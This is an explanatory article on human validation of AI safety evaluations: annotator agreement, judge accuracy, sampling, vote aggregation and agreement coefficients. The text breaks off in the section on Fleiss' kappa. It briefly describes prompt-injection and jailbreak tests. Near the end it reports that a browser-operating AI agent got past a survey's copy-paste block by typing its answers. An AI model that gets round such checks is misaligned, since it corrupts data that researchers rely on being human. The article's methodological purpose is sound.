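# Human validation of AI evaluation data: annotator agreement, sample sizes and the cost of checking by hand

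## What human validation checks

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring an AI system's output on each one. An item may be a question, a programming task with its tests, or a prompt with the model's response to it. Every benchmark score depends on labels, such as "correct" for an answer or "harmful" for a response. In human validation, people called annotators (or raters, in some papers) follow written instructions to check these labels, usually on a sample because checking all of them costs too much. In safety testing, annotators often also check an automated judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that classifies every response as harmful or not. The published score is a count of the judge's classifications.

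OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports a typical score for resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to make an AI agent obey them instead of its user. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from an earlier figure of 96.23%. Failures therefore fell from 377 in 10,000 attacks to 21. With so few failures left, misgrading just 20 attacks in 10,000 could nearly double the failure rate or reduce it almost to zero.

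The 99.79% result is valid only if each attack was real, able to succeed against a weaker model, and had a clear rule for what counts as success. The reference labels, which the testers treat as correct, must also be correct, and the judge, the program or model that graded the full set, must have decided as a careful person would. Human validation therefore needs to check the item, the reference label and the judge's verdict. A good result on one is little evidence about the others.

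### Item, reference label and verdict

Someone has to check whether the prompts themselves are fair tests, because checking the labels on responses won't reveal a flawed prompt. For example, a benchmark might classify a prompt as adversarial when it only asks for the boiling point of acetone. Any answer is harmless, so the annotators and the judge will agree on that label, and the benchmark will credit the model with resisting an attack even though the prompt wasn't one.

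An item also needs a rule for how to label it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a guard for AI agents, gives every attack its own target and an observable sign of success, and it does not count an agent as having failed merely for reading malicious text. Without such a rule, two careful people could label the same run in opposite ways.

A test set can mislead even when each item in it is valid. OpenAI built one group of safety tests around real conversations that its existing models were not handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For a test of known jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse), it used attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, a result OpenAI calls expected. The comparison is therefore biased towards the newer model, even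 though each prompt may be a valid attack.

The reference label can be wrong even when the item itself is sound. In a multiple-choice test, this label is the answer key; in a safety benchmark, it is usually a human judgement of a response. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to redo work that experts had already labelled. One task asked which sense of "president" a sentence used. For a sentence beginning "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", the expert label was "head of a company". The non-experts voted nine to one against this label, which was wrong. It was the only such error in 177 items, but any system that answered that item correctly would have been marked wrong.

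Whether a safety label is right usually depends on what the instructions count as harm. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, scored responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or above counted as harmful. They were asked to judge whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count. *Defense-as-Skill* counts an attack as successful only if the required effect occurs. Both approaches are defensible, but their attack success rates (the share of adversarial attempts that draw a harmful response) measure different things.

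Some responses are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters independently sort 240 responses into safe, ambiguous or partial, and harmful, then reconcile their disagreements. Only 132 ended up with a clear label of safe or harmful. For the other 108, a judge that must answer yes or no has no right answer. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so the proportion of unclear cases in ordinary data is probably lower.

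The last thing to check is the verdict, meaning whether a person reading the same response would agree with the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers attacked four openly available models with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and ran a judge on the responses. People then labelled 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so people agreed with fewer than a quarter of the flags. The percentages printed beside those counts are swapped, but the counts look right because the paper also describes labels becoming rarer as the harm score rises. In a small check of the human labels, the team reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed on harmful or harmless in 95% of cases.

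The judge in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) did far better. It decides whether a reported software flaw matches a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 random findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed on all 50, and the judge's decisions matched theirs on 48. But the judge had documented evidence to compare each finding with, and it was not assessing the output of attacks that distort a model's prose. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do on other kinds of items.

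### A worked example

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 responses from a model and flags 800 of them, or 8%, as harmful. The researchers draw 200 of the 10,000 at random, and two annotators each label all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. They agree that 4 are harmful and 186 are harmless. They disagree on the remaining 10, and each annotator labels 5 of those harmful.

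Either annotator working alone would have reported 9 harmful responses out of 200, or 4.5%. The two disagreed on 10 responses. Adjudication settles these disagreements, either through discussion or through a ruling by another person, usually one with more expertise. Here, it labels 3 of the 10 harmful and 7 harmless, which brings the total to 7 harmful responses, or 3.5%. Depending on how strict the adjudicator was, the figure could have been anywhere from 2% to 7%. The annotators agreed on 95% of the responses, but most of those were easy, and some agreement would occur by chance, which agreement coefficients correct for.

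The 3.5% is an estimate of prevalence, the share of items that belong to the class of interest, taking the adjudicated label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also treats the human label as the truth, assuming that people agree or that a fixed procedure has resolved their disagreement.

Another random sample of 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value for about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For 7 out of 200, Wilson's formula, a standard choice for proportions, gives 1.7% to 7.0%, or about 170 to 700 harmful responses in the full set.

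The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If we treat the 10,000 responses as a sample of what the model might produce, the judge's 8% also has an interval, roughly 7.5% to 8.5%. It is much narrower because it is based on 10,000 responses rather than 200. But it estimates how often the judge flags a response, and the human figure of 3.5% suggests that this differs from how often responses are harmful.

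Developers do report margins of error. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) gives the model's harmless response rate as 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, and the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slight drop in election-integrity results as within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues note that existing methods for calculating error bars on benchmark scores assume the grader's labels are true. A grader can therefore be badly wrong without widening the margin.

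To find out how wrong the judge is, the researchers compare its verdicts with the adjudicated labels on the same 200 responses, which then serve as a calibration sample. Suppose the judge flagged 16 of them, the same 8% as in the full set, and the comparison came out like this:

| Adjudicated label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Harmless | 10 | 183 | 193 |
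| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, here 6 of 7 (86%). Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes, here 183 of 193 (95%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here only 6 of 16 (37.5%).

Precision is low despite the high sensitivity and specificity because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 193 to 7, so a 5% error rate on the harmless responses produces more flags than an 86% success rate on the harmful ones. If half the responses were harmful, the same judge's precision would rise to about 94%. Precision therefore depends on both the judge and the set of responses. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between sets, though they too can shift when the new responses are harder to read.

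Overall agreement is a poor substitute for any of them. The judge in the table agrees with the adjudicated labels on 189 of the 200 responses, or 94.5%. A judge that passed every response would agree on 193, or 96.5%, but its sensitivity would be zero. Lee and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which sensitivity is measured on correct answers. A judge that accepts every answer then has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it reports 100% accuracy for any model.

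How researchers choose the sample also determines which of these quantities they can estimate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only flagged responses, because most attacks fail and one attack method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Those labels can be used to measure the precision of the judge that flagged the responses, but not its sensitivity, because nobody looked for harmful responses among those it passed. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, people rated a sample weighted towards disputed cases, and the paper warns readers not to treat its proportions as attack success rates.

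*Defense-as-Skill* audited equal numbers of attacks that a judge had called successes and failures. It reports 94% agreement for the judge used in building the dataset and 98% for the one used in the final evaluation. In every error, the judge had called a failed attack a success. Because reported successes made up only half the sample, the 94% implies that about 88% of the first judge's reported successes were real. With equal sampling, agreement for the judge in the table would fall from 94.5% to about 68%. So an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers picked the items.

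*Defense-as-Skill* also cautions that a sample with no wrongly passed attacks does not mean the population has none. In the table, one of the 184 passed responses was harmful. At that rate, about 50 of the 9,200 responses that the judge passed in the full set would be harmful, and an audit of 50 passed responses would find none of them about three times in four.

A random sample avoids these distortions and lets the researchers estimate everything at once, but it can leave few responses for some estimates. The 86% sensitivity is based on only seven responses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%.

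### Where three to five labels per item came from

Validation studies commonly use two annotators per response. For benchmark labels themselves, three to five annotators usually vote on each label. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the three-to-five custom to Snow and colleagues and note that it comes from the machine learning literature, not from work on evaluation.

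Snow and colleagues tested whether cheap labels could replace expensive ones. They collected ten non-expert labels for every item in five language tasks. In one task, people rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. The researchers averaged the ratings of increasing numbers of non-experts to find how many were needed for the average to track the experts' ratings as closely as a single expert did. Over all seven scales, it took four.

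Even within this one task, the number of non-experts needed to match one expert varied widely around the average of four. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten fell short. Each comparison was also with a single expert, whose own agreement with other experts was moderate on several of the scales.

Snow and colleagues then trained a simple emotion-recognition program on the labels. On five of the seven scales, a program trained on one non-expert label per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. The researchers suggest that individual labellers, including experts, have strong biases, and that collecting labels from many people dilutes those biases. A program that learns from many examples can also average out a fair amount of error in its training data. Errors are harder to absorb in a test set, where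 a wrong reference label directly affects the score. If annotators tend to err in the same direction, adding items does not remove the error.

A vote among three to five annotators also hides how much they disagreed. A response that three of five call harmful gets the same label as one that all five call harmful. Pandita and colleagues kept the disagreement in their data and studied how many labels it takes to compare two models repeatably. The smallest total numbers of labels that worked almost always included more than ten labels per item.

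## How several annotators produce one label

The quality of a vote among annotators depends on which items they saw, what instructions they received, and whether they judged alone. Two safety studies document these conditions in some detail. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label single sentences from reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a request before it answers. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and sent them to four models. After the experiments, two people checked a sample of the responses.

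### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, chance decides how many responses come from each model or type of attack. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, people relabelled 75 randomly chosen runs that a panel of language models had already judged. They disagreed with the panel on seven runs, all from models in two of the benchmark's four tiers. Agreement was 84% on the 45 runs from those two tiers and 100% on the 30 runs from the other two. If the sample had happened to include more runs from the tiers with full agreement, the panel would have looked better than it was.

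Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the responses into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. Zhou and colleagues had 36 strata, one for each combination of four models and nine language arrangements. They drew five or six responses at random from each, 185 out of 6,830 in all. If strata differ in size, researchers must weight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its share of the full set. Here each stratum held about 190 responses, and weighting barely changed the results.

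These strata guaranteed coverage of every model, but only 15 of the 185 responses were unsafe. To find more, researchers can stratify by the judge's verdict. If they drew 100 of the 800 flagged responses in the worked example and 100 of the 9,200 that the judge passed, they would expect about 38 harmful responses instead of 7, at the error rates in the earlier table. However, each sampled response that the judge passed would then represent 92 responses, so each harmful one among them would add 92 to the estimated total.

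Some researchers select items for difficulty or relevance. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, studied how people judge distress in Reddit posts. From each of six forums, they took 160 posts that keyword searches and a language model had picked out as relevant, plus 40 drawn at random before that filtering. They warn that the filtered posts may contain unusually obvious signs of distress, so they reran their main analyses on the random posts. Researchers need a random portion like this to tell how much the selection affected the result.

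### Instructions and annotators

Kakkar and colleagues defined 16 kinds of sentence and wrote rules for telling similar ones apart. For example, a sentence warning that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it then gives harmful help.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports low agreement among annotators whose guidelines for labelling evaluative language didn't specify whether to count opinions that a sentence only implied. The researchers also struggled to assess the labels because they couldn't tell which words each annotator had reacted to. They recommend having annotators mark the expression that prompted each label.

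A pilot exposes such gaps while they are still easy to fix. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents, two annotators revised the instructions until they agreed on every label for 10 items. Those items were then included in the 100 used to test automated labelling. Pilot items are better left out of the final set, because annotators who have discussed an item no longer judge it independently.

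*HarmThoughts* seems to have used the same material for its pilot and its test. The researchers developed their definitions on 691 sentences from 13 traces, and the annotators then labelled a set with the same number of sentences and traces. If these are the same sentences, the definitions already fitted them, and agreement on new traces could be lower.

Kakkar and colleagues also screened their annotators. Twelve candidates labelled test sentences, with an emphasis on easily confused pairs, and the eight who scored above 60% were selected. The screening would have excluded people who hadn't understood the definitions. But it used isolated sentences, and some labels depend on what the model does next, so a good score was only partial evidence of skill at the real task.

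Annotators recruited online without much training can be less accurate. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 Americans through an online panel to redo labelling tasks from 14 published papers, with 20 texts per task. These workers agreed with the human coders less often than language models did, on both the reliable and the less reliable tasks.

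### Keeping judgements blind and independent

An annotator who sees that the judge has flagged a response may look harder for harm or go along with the verdict. Either would bias the comparison between annotator and judge. Knowing which model wrote the response could also bias an annotator who expects that model to be safe. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave each annotator only the original request in English, the full response and the scoring instructions, and hid the model, the language arrangement and the automatic labels.

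A benchmark's answer key also needs to be hidden from the annotators who check it. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, wrote 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and had a second person answer 180 of them from the source passages alone. If that person had only been asked to approve the existing answers, they could easily have accepted a plausible wrong one.

Hiding too much can also distort labels, because some context is part of what raters are judging. Aquilina and colleagues chose some raters to match a post's community, such as veterans for a veterans' forum, and told them which forum the post came from. Other raters were outsiders and saw only the text. The matched raters' odds of agreeing with the community's overall label were 1.18 times the outsiders' odds. The design can't separate the effect of knowing the source from that of belonging to the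 community, but the result suggests that researchers should decide what a fair reader would need to know before they remove information.

Independence also means that annotators don't see or discuss each other's labels until they have finished. Otherwise a confident annotator can sway the rest, and their agreement no longer counts as separate evidence. Kakkar and colleagues split their eight annotators into two groups of four, who labelled different traces, so every sentence had four independent labels.

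A project with two annotators may still collect only one label for some items. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *DANGERLENS* a human audit of 700 pairs, each a harmful prompt and a word that their method had extracted from a model's internal state. Only 100 pairs received two labels. The 94% agreement on those pairs is indirect evidence about the other 600, which had no second label to help reveal mistakes.

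### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the most common one. Suppose three annotators must choose between "harmful" and "harmless", each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This is the sum of the 51.2% chance that all three are right and the 38.4% chance that exactly two are. With five annotators, the majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens 94.2% of the time. Adding annotators helps much less when each is less accurate. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three annotators and 68.3% with five.

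The gain from majority voting depends largely on annotators making independent errors. Suppose 10% of the responses mislead everyone, perhaps because the instructions don't cover them, and the annotators err independently on the rest. If each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority vote of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and a vote of five 89.0%. Adding more annotators cannot raise accuracy above 90%. If the annotators share all their errors, accuracy stays at 80% however many of them vote.

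Voting can even reduce accuracy on items that most people get wrong. If a response describes a harmful chemical procedure in innocent wording, and each annotator has a 40% chance of spotting the danger, a majority of three will label it correctly 35.2% of the time and a majority of five only 31.7%.

An even number of annotators can tie, and an odd number can also split without a clear winner when there are many categories. Kakkar and colleagues had four annotators label each sentence from a set of 16 labels. They jointly reviewed the disagreements before taking the majority label.

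### Weighting annotators by their errors

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing any of the true labels. The method works because accurate annotators tend to agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person assigns each label to items of each true class. For two classes, the table is determined by the annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The model therefore allows annotators to differ in the kind of errors they make as well as the number. For example, one annotator may miss harmful responses while another labels harmless ones as harmful.

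Write $\pi_k$ for the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ for the probability that annotator $m$ gives label $j$ to such an item. The label that annotator $m$ gave item $i$ is $z_{im}$. The estimation starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and works out a first set of error rates from it. It then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step calculates the probability of each possible true label $y_i$ from the current error rates:

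$$p(y_i = k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

The other step recalculates the class shares and error rates, counting each item fractionally according to those probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p(y_i = k), \qquad \theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im}=j} p(y_i = k)}{\sum_i p(y_i = k)}$$

Better estimates of the annotators' error rates give better label probabilities, which then improve the error-rate estimates. The loop stops when another round barely changes the estimates. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM.

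To see the weighting at work, suppose the loop ends with 4% of responses harmful. Annotator A catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly labels 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. Annotators B and C each catch only 50% and wrongly label 2.5%. If A alone calls a response harmful, the two products are:

- harmful: 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0090
- harmless: 0.96 × 0.005 × 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.0046

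The probability that the response is harmful is therefore 0.0090 ÷ 0.0136, or about 66%, so A's label prevails over the other two. If B alone calls it harmful, the same calculation gives about 4%. A majority vote would label both responses harmless.

The two annotators in the worked example don't provide enough information for this. Both called the same 4 responses harmful, and each called 5 others harmful. The error rates of A and B above would produce almost exactly those counts, but so would the same rates with A and B swapped, so the labels alone can't show which annotator is more careful. With two possible labels, the model needs at least three annotators, or some items whose true label the researchers already know.

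Items with known labels are useful even with a larger team. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled video clips, set aside a trusted subset with five independent annotations per clip, fixed the labels of those clips, and used them to calculate a starting error rate for each annotator. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language-model classifiers as annotators and set the starting values from 400 human labels.

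*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item, some of them from adversarial annotators. Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the adversarial annotators, and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Safety labelling resembles this last case when harm is easy to overlook. Simply weighting annotators by their agreement with the consensus hardly improved on majority vote; with three votes per item, each annotator supplies a third of the consensus that sets the weights.

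However, the simulated votes were independent, and the Dawid–Skene model also assumes that votes are independent once the true label is fixed. The model removes individual bias, but it can't detect a bias that most of the team shares. If most annotators misread the same instruction, they will agree with each other, and the loop will assign them high accuracy and discount anyone who read it correctly.

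Dawid–Skene also needs enough items to estimate each annotator's error rates. If a sample of 200 responses contains 7 harmful ones, each annotator's sensitivity is estimated from only those 7. With the 16 labels in *HarmThoughts*, the model would have to estimate 240 error rates for each annotator from only about 350 labelled sentences. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) defends plain majority vote partly on these grounds. It cites earlier comparisons in which voting beat Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 good annotators because the more complex model overfitted the noise. For a typical safety validation, with two or three annotators and few harmful responses, a vote followed by adjudication is usually the sounder choice. Dawid–Skene is better suited to large projects in which many people of uneven quality each label many items.

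Among later models, GLAD accounts for item difficulty and MACE targets spammers. In GLAD, an annotator with ability $\alpha$ labels an item of easiness $\beta$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$. An annotator of ability 2 would be correct 88% of the time on items of easiness 1 and 73% of the time on items of easiness 0.5. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) summarises MACE as a model in which each annotator either gives the true label or produces noise.

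### When one harmful label is enough

A stricter rule takes the most severe label, so a response counts as harmful if any annotator calls it harmful. The table compares this rule with others for the 10,000 responses in the worked example, assuming 350 are truly harmful. Each annotator independently catches 80% of the harmful responses and wrongly labels 2.5% of the harmless ones as harmful.

| Rule | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses labelled harmful | Reported harmful rate |
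|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 280 | 241 | 5.2% |
| Majority of three | 314 | 18 | 3.3% |
| Any of three | 347 | 706 | 10.5% |
| All three | 179 | 0 | 1.8% |

The most-severe rule misses only 3 harmful responses, but two-thirds of the responses it labels harmful are harmless. Its reported rate also rises with the number of annotators. With five annotators instead of three, the rate would be 15.0%, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Attack success rates from two benchmarks that use this rule therefore aren't comparable if the benchmarks use different numbers of annotators.

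If a response counts as unsafe whenever any annotator flags it, the strictest annotator may decide nearly every label. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, two automated judges assessed the same 2,376 responses. One flagged 152 as unsafe (6.4%), and the other flagged 147 of those and 266 others (17.4%). Counting every response that either judge flagged would have given 17.6%, so the rule would have done little more than choose the stricter threshold. Both judges were language models, but a strict and a lenient human annotator could produce the same pattern.

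The rule may still suit a safety benchmark where a missed case would have serious consequences, or where only one annotator has the knowledge to recognise the danger. If a chemist and two generalists read a synthesis route and only the chemist labels it "harmful", the generalists should not outvote the chemist. The rule also works well as a filter if an expert then reviews every response that any annotator called harmful and removes the false alarms. In the table, the expert would read 1,053 responses instead of 10,000. Without that review, the rule is a poor way to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

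### Adjudication

Zhou and colleagues had two annotators label 185 responses. The annotators gave the same refusal label to 183 of them. They also agreed on whether the response was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases. The researchers excluded the other two responses, which had been rated "uncertain", from this figure instead of counting them as safe. They settled the remaining five unresolved labels on four responses themselves.

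Adjudication decided only five of the 370 labels, but three of them concerned unsafe content, the rarer outcome. The annotators had agreed on 14 unsafe responses, so the final count could have been anywhere from 14 to 17, and it was 15. The researchers who adjudicated had also designed the experiment, so an outside adjudicator would have been more convincing. But they kept both annotators' original ratings alongside the final decisions, so others can check what adjudication changed.

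Kakkar and colleagues resolved disagreements by discussion, with all the annotators and researchers present, and tightened the definitions as they went. Discussion helps reveal misread sentences and ambiguous rules, but it also lets the people who wrote the definitions talk others into their reading. If a rule changes, labels assigned under the old version may need redoing, including those everyone had agreed on.

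*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) makes the usual argument that adjudicated labels should be closer to the truth than independent ones. That seems reasonable when the adjudicator knows more or looks more carefully, but adjudication normally covers only disputed items. In the worked example, nobody rechecks the 186 responses that both annotators called harmless. If both missed the same subtle harm, the error stays in the reference labels. Rechecking a small random sample of the agreed items would give some idea of how common such errors are.

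Adjudication sometimes shows that annotators did not really disagree. Pall reviewed all eight numerical questions on which the second person's answer did not match the key. In every case the two answers were equivalent and differed only in details such as currency symbols, units or the amount of working shown. Counting these mismatches as disagreements would have made 18% of the numerical answers look doubtful.

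### Annotators who consult a language model

All these methods assume that the labels come from people. If three annotators paste a response into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, a majority vote counts that verdict three times, and Dawid–Skene will estimate that all three annotators are highly reliable. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the automated judge, the validation compares that model with itself.

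Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used it on evaluation tasks, although internal rules banned tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly, as well as AI detectors. Neither report establishes how widespread the practice is.

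Estimates of language-model use in written survey answers vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute questionnaire on two recruitment platforms in mid-2025 and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the Mechanical Turk figure may reflect organised fraud or random clicking, because about 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses and the figure includes people who merely said they had used AI.

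Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen signs that workers used language models. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing these signs.

Those 44 researchers relied mostly on a machine-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Speed looks like a doubtful clue, because the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than everyone else, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, although the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin had more success by recording what people did on the page. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something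 for every open question. They had no independent proof of who had used a model, so nobody knows how many users this method missed.

Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group that could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. AI agents that operate a web browser can also get around the block. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent completed the survey in 18 of 30 attempts with pasting disabled, because it entered text without pasting. It refused all 30 times when the survey explicitly asked for human answers.

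None of these rates carries over directly to safety labelling. Annotators who only click "harmful" or "harmless" don't need to paste anything back, so researchers lose the most useful signal in Xu and Malkin's study. There is also no prose to sound machine-written. Ordinary attention checks don't help much either, because language models pass them. The labels may be more useful evidence. An annotator who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a particular model, when the other annotators don't, is probably consulting it. Researchers can check for this by mixing in responses that they have already adjudicated and that popular models are known to get wrong.

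## How agreement coefficients are calculated

Researchers have several agreement coefficients to choose from, each with its own way of correcting for luck. For the two annotators in the worked example they range from 0.42 to 0.945, all calculated from the same labels:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 186 | 191 |
| Total | 9 | 191 | 200 |

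Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of items on which both annotators gave the same label. Here it is 190 out of 200, or 95%.

Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that percent agreement is hard to compare between studies. Two people who pick labels at random agree half the time if there are two labels but a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each call a random 95% of sentences "statements" and the rest "requests", they will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

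### The common formula

Most coefficients compare the observed agreement, $A_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement and the annotators reach 95%, they exceed chance by 45 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the coefficient is 0.90. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

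The coefficients differ mainly in $A_e$, the agreement expected by chance. Nobody can observe $A_e$, because it depends on an assumption about how people would label if they weren't responding to the same content. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn that the word "chance" can obscure this assumption.

### What each coefficient counts as chance

Randolph's free-marginal kappa assumes that a guessing annotator is equally likely to pick any label, so with $q$ labels, $A_e$ is $1/q$. With two labels, harmful and harmless, $A_e$ is 0.5, and the worked example gives (0.95 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.90. For two annotators, the same formula is also called S or the G-index, and if there are only two labels, it is also called prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). Its weakness is that adding labels nobody uses raises the result. If the instructions had offered a third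 label, "uncertain", that neither annotator chose, the coefficient would have risen to 0.925.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, uses each annotator's own labelling habits. If $p_{Ak}$ and $p_{Bk}$ are the shares of items to which A and B give label $k$, then:

$$A_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk}$$

Each annotator in the example called 4.5% of the responses harmful. If they had scattered those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 91.4% of the responses, nearly always on "harmless":

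$$A_e = 0.045^2 + 0.955^2 = 0.914, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.914}{1 - 0.914} = 0.42$$

Scott's pi, from 1955, pools both annotators' labels and assumes that each annotator guesses at the pooled rates. Because A and B used "harmful" equally often, pi is also 0.42. When annotators' rates differ, pi is lower than kappa, because Cohen's formula gives a lower estimate of chance agreement and so counts more of the observed agreement as above chance.

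Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled rates for the most common use of these coefficients, in which two people label a small sample and one person then labels each remaining item. Researchers who do this need to know how well any two people would agree under the same instructions, so a consistent difference between annotators should count fully as disagreement. Artstein and Poesio add that the choice of rates rarely changes the result much.

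The choice between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi can matter when the two labels' rates are far apart. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared two labels for 41,944 prompt-response pairs, one for whether the prompt was malicious and one for whether a judge found the response harmful. About 53% of the prompts were malicious but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the labels matched on 50.46% of pairs. Expected chance agreement is 47% under Cohen's formula, which gives a kappa of 0.06, slightly above chance. It is 59% under Scott's, which gives a pi of about −0.22, well below chance.

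AC1 assumes that annotators guess only when they don't know the answer, and are otherwise right. Gwet (2008) proposed this model in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objecting that Cohen and Scott treat every label as a possible guess. Under Gwet's model, two annotators can agree by chance only if at least one of them guessed, and a guess between two labels matches the other annotator's label half the time.

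That leaves the question of how often anyone guesses. Pure guessing would produce an even split between the labels, so Gwet takes an uneven split as a sign that guessing was rare. If $p$ is the pooled share of harmful labels, the estimated chance that someone was guessing is $4p(1-p)$, and half of that is the expected agreement:

$$A_e = 2p(1-p)$$

In the example, the chance of guessing is 17% and the expected agreement is 0.086, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.086) ÷ (1 − 0.086) = 0.945. With two labels, AC1's expected agreement equals 1 minus Scott's. As one label becomes more common, Scott's figure rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0, which is why the two coefficients differ so much on rare harms.

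### More than two annotators, and missing labels

With three or more annotators, some may agree on a response while others don't. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, therefore counts pairs. If $n_{ik}$ of the $c$ annotators give item $i$ the label $k$, the share of pairs that agree on that item is:

$$\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

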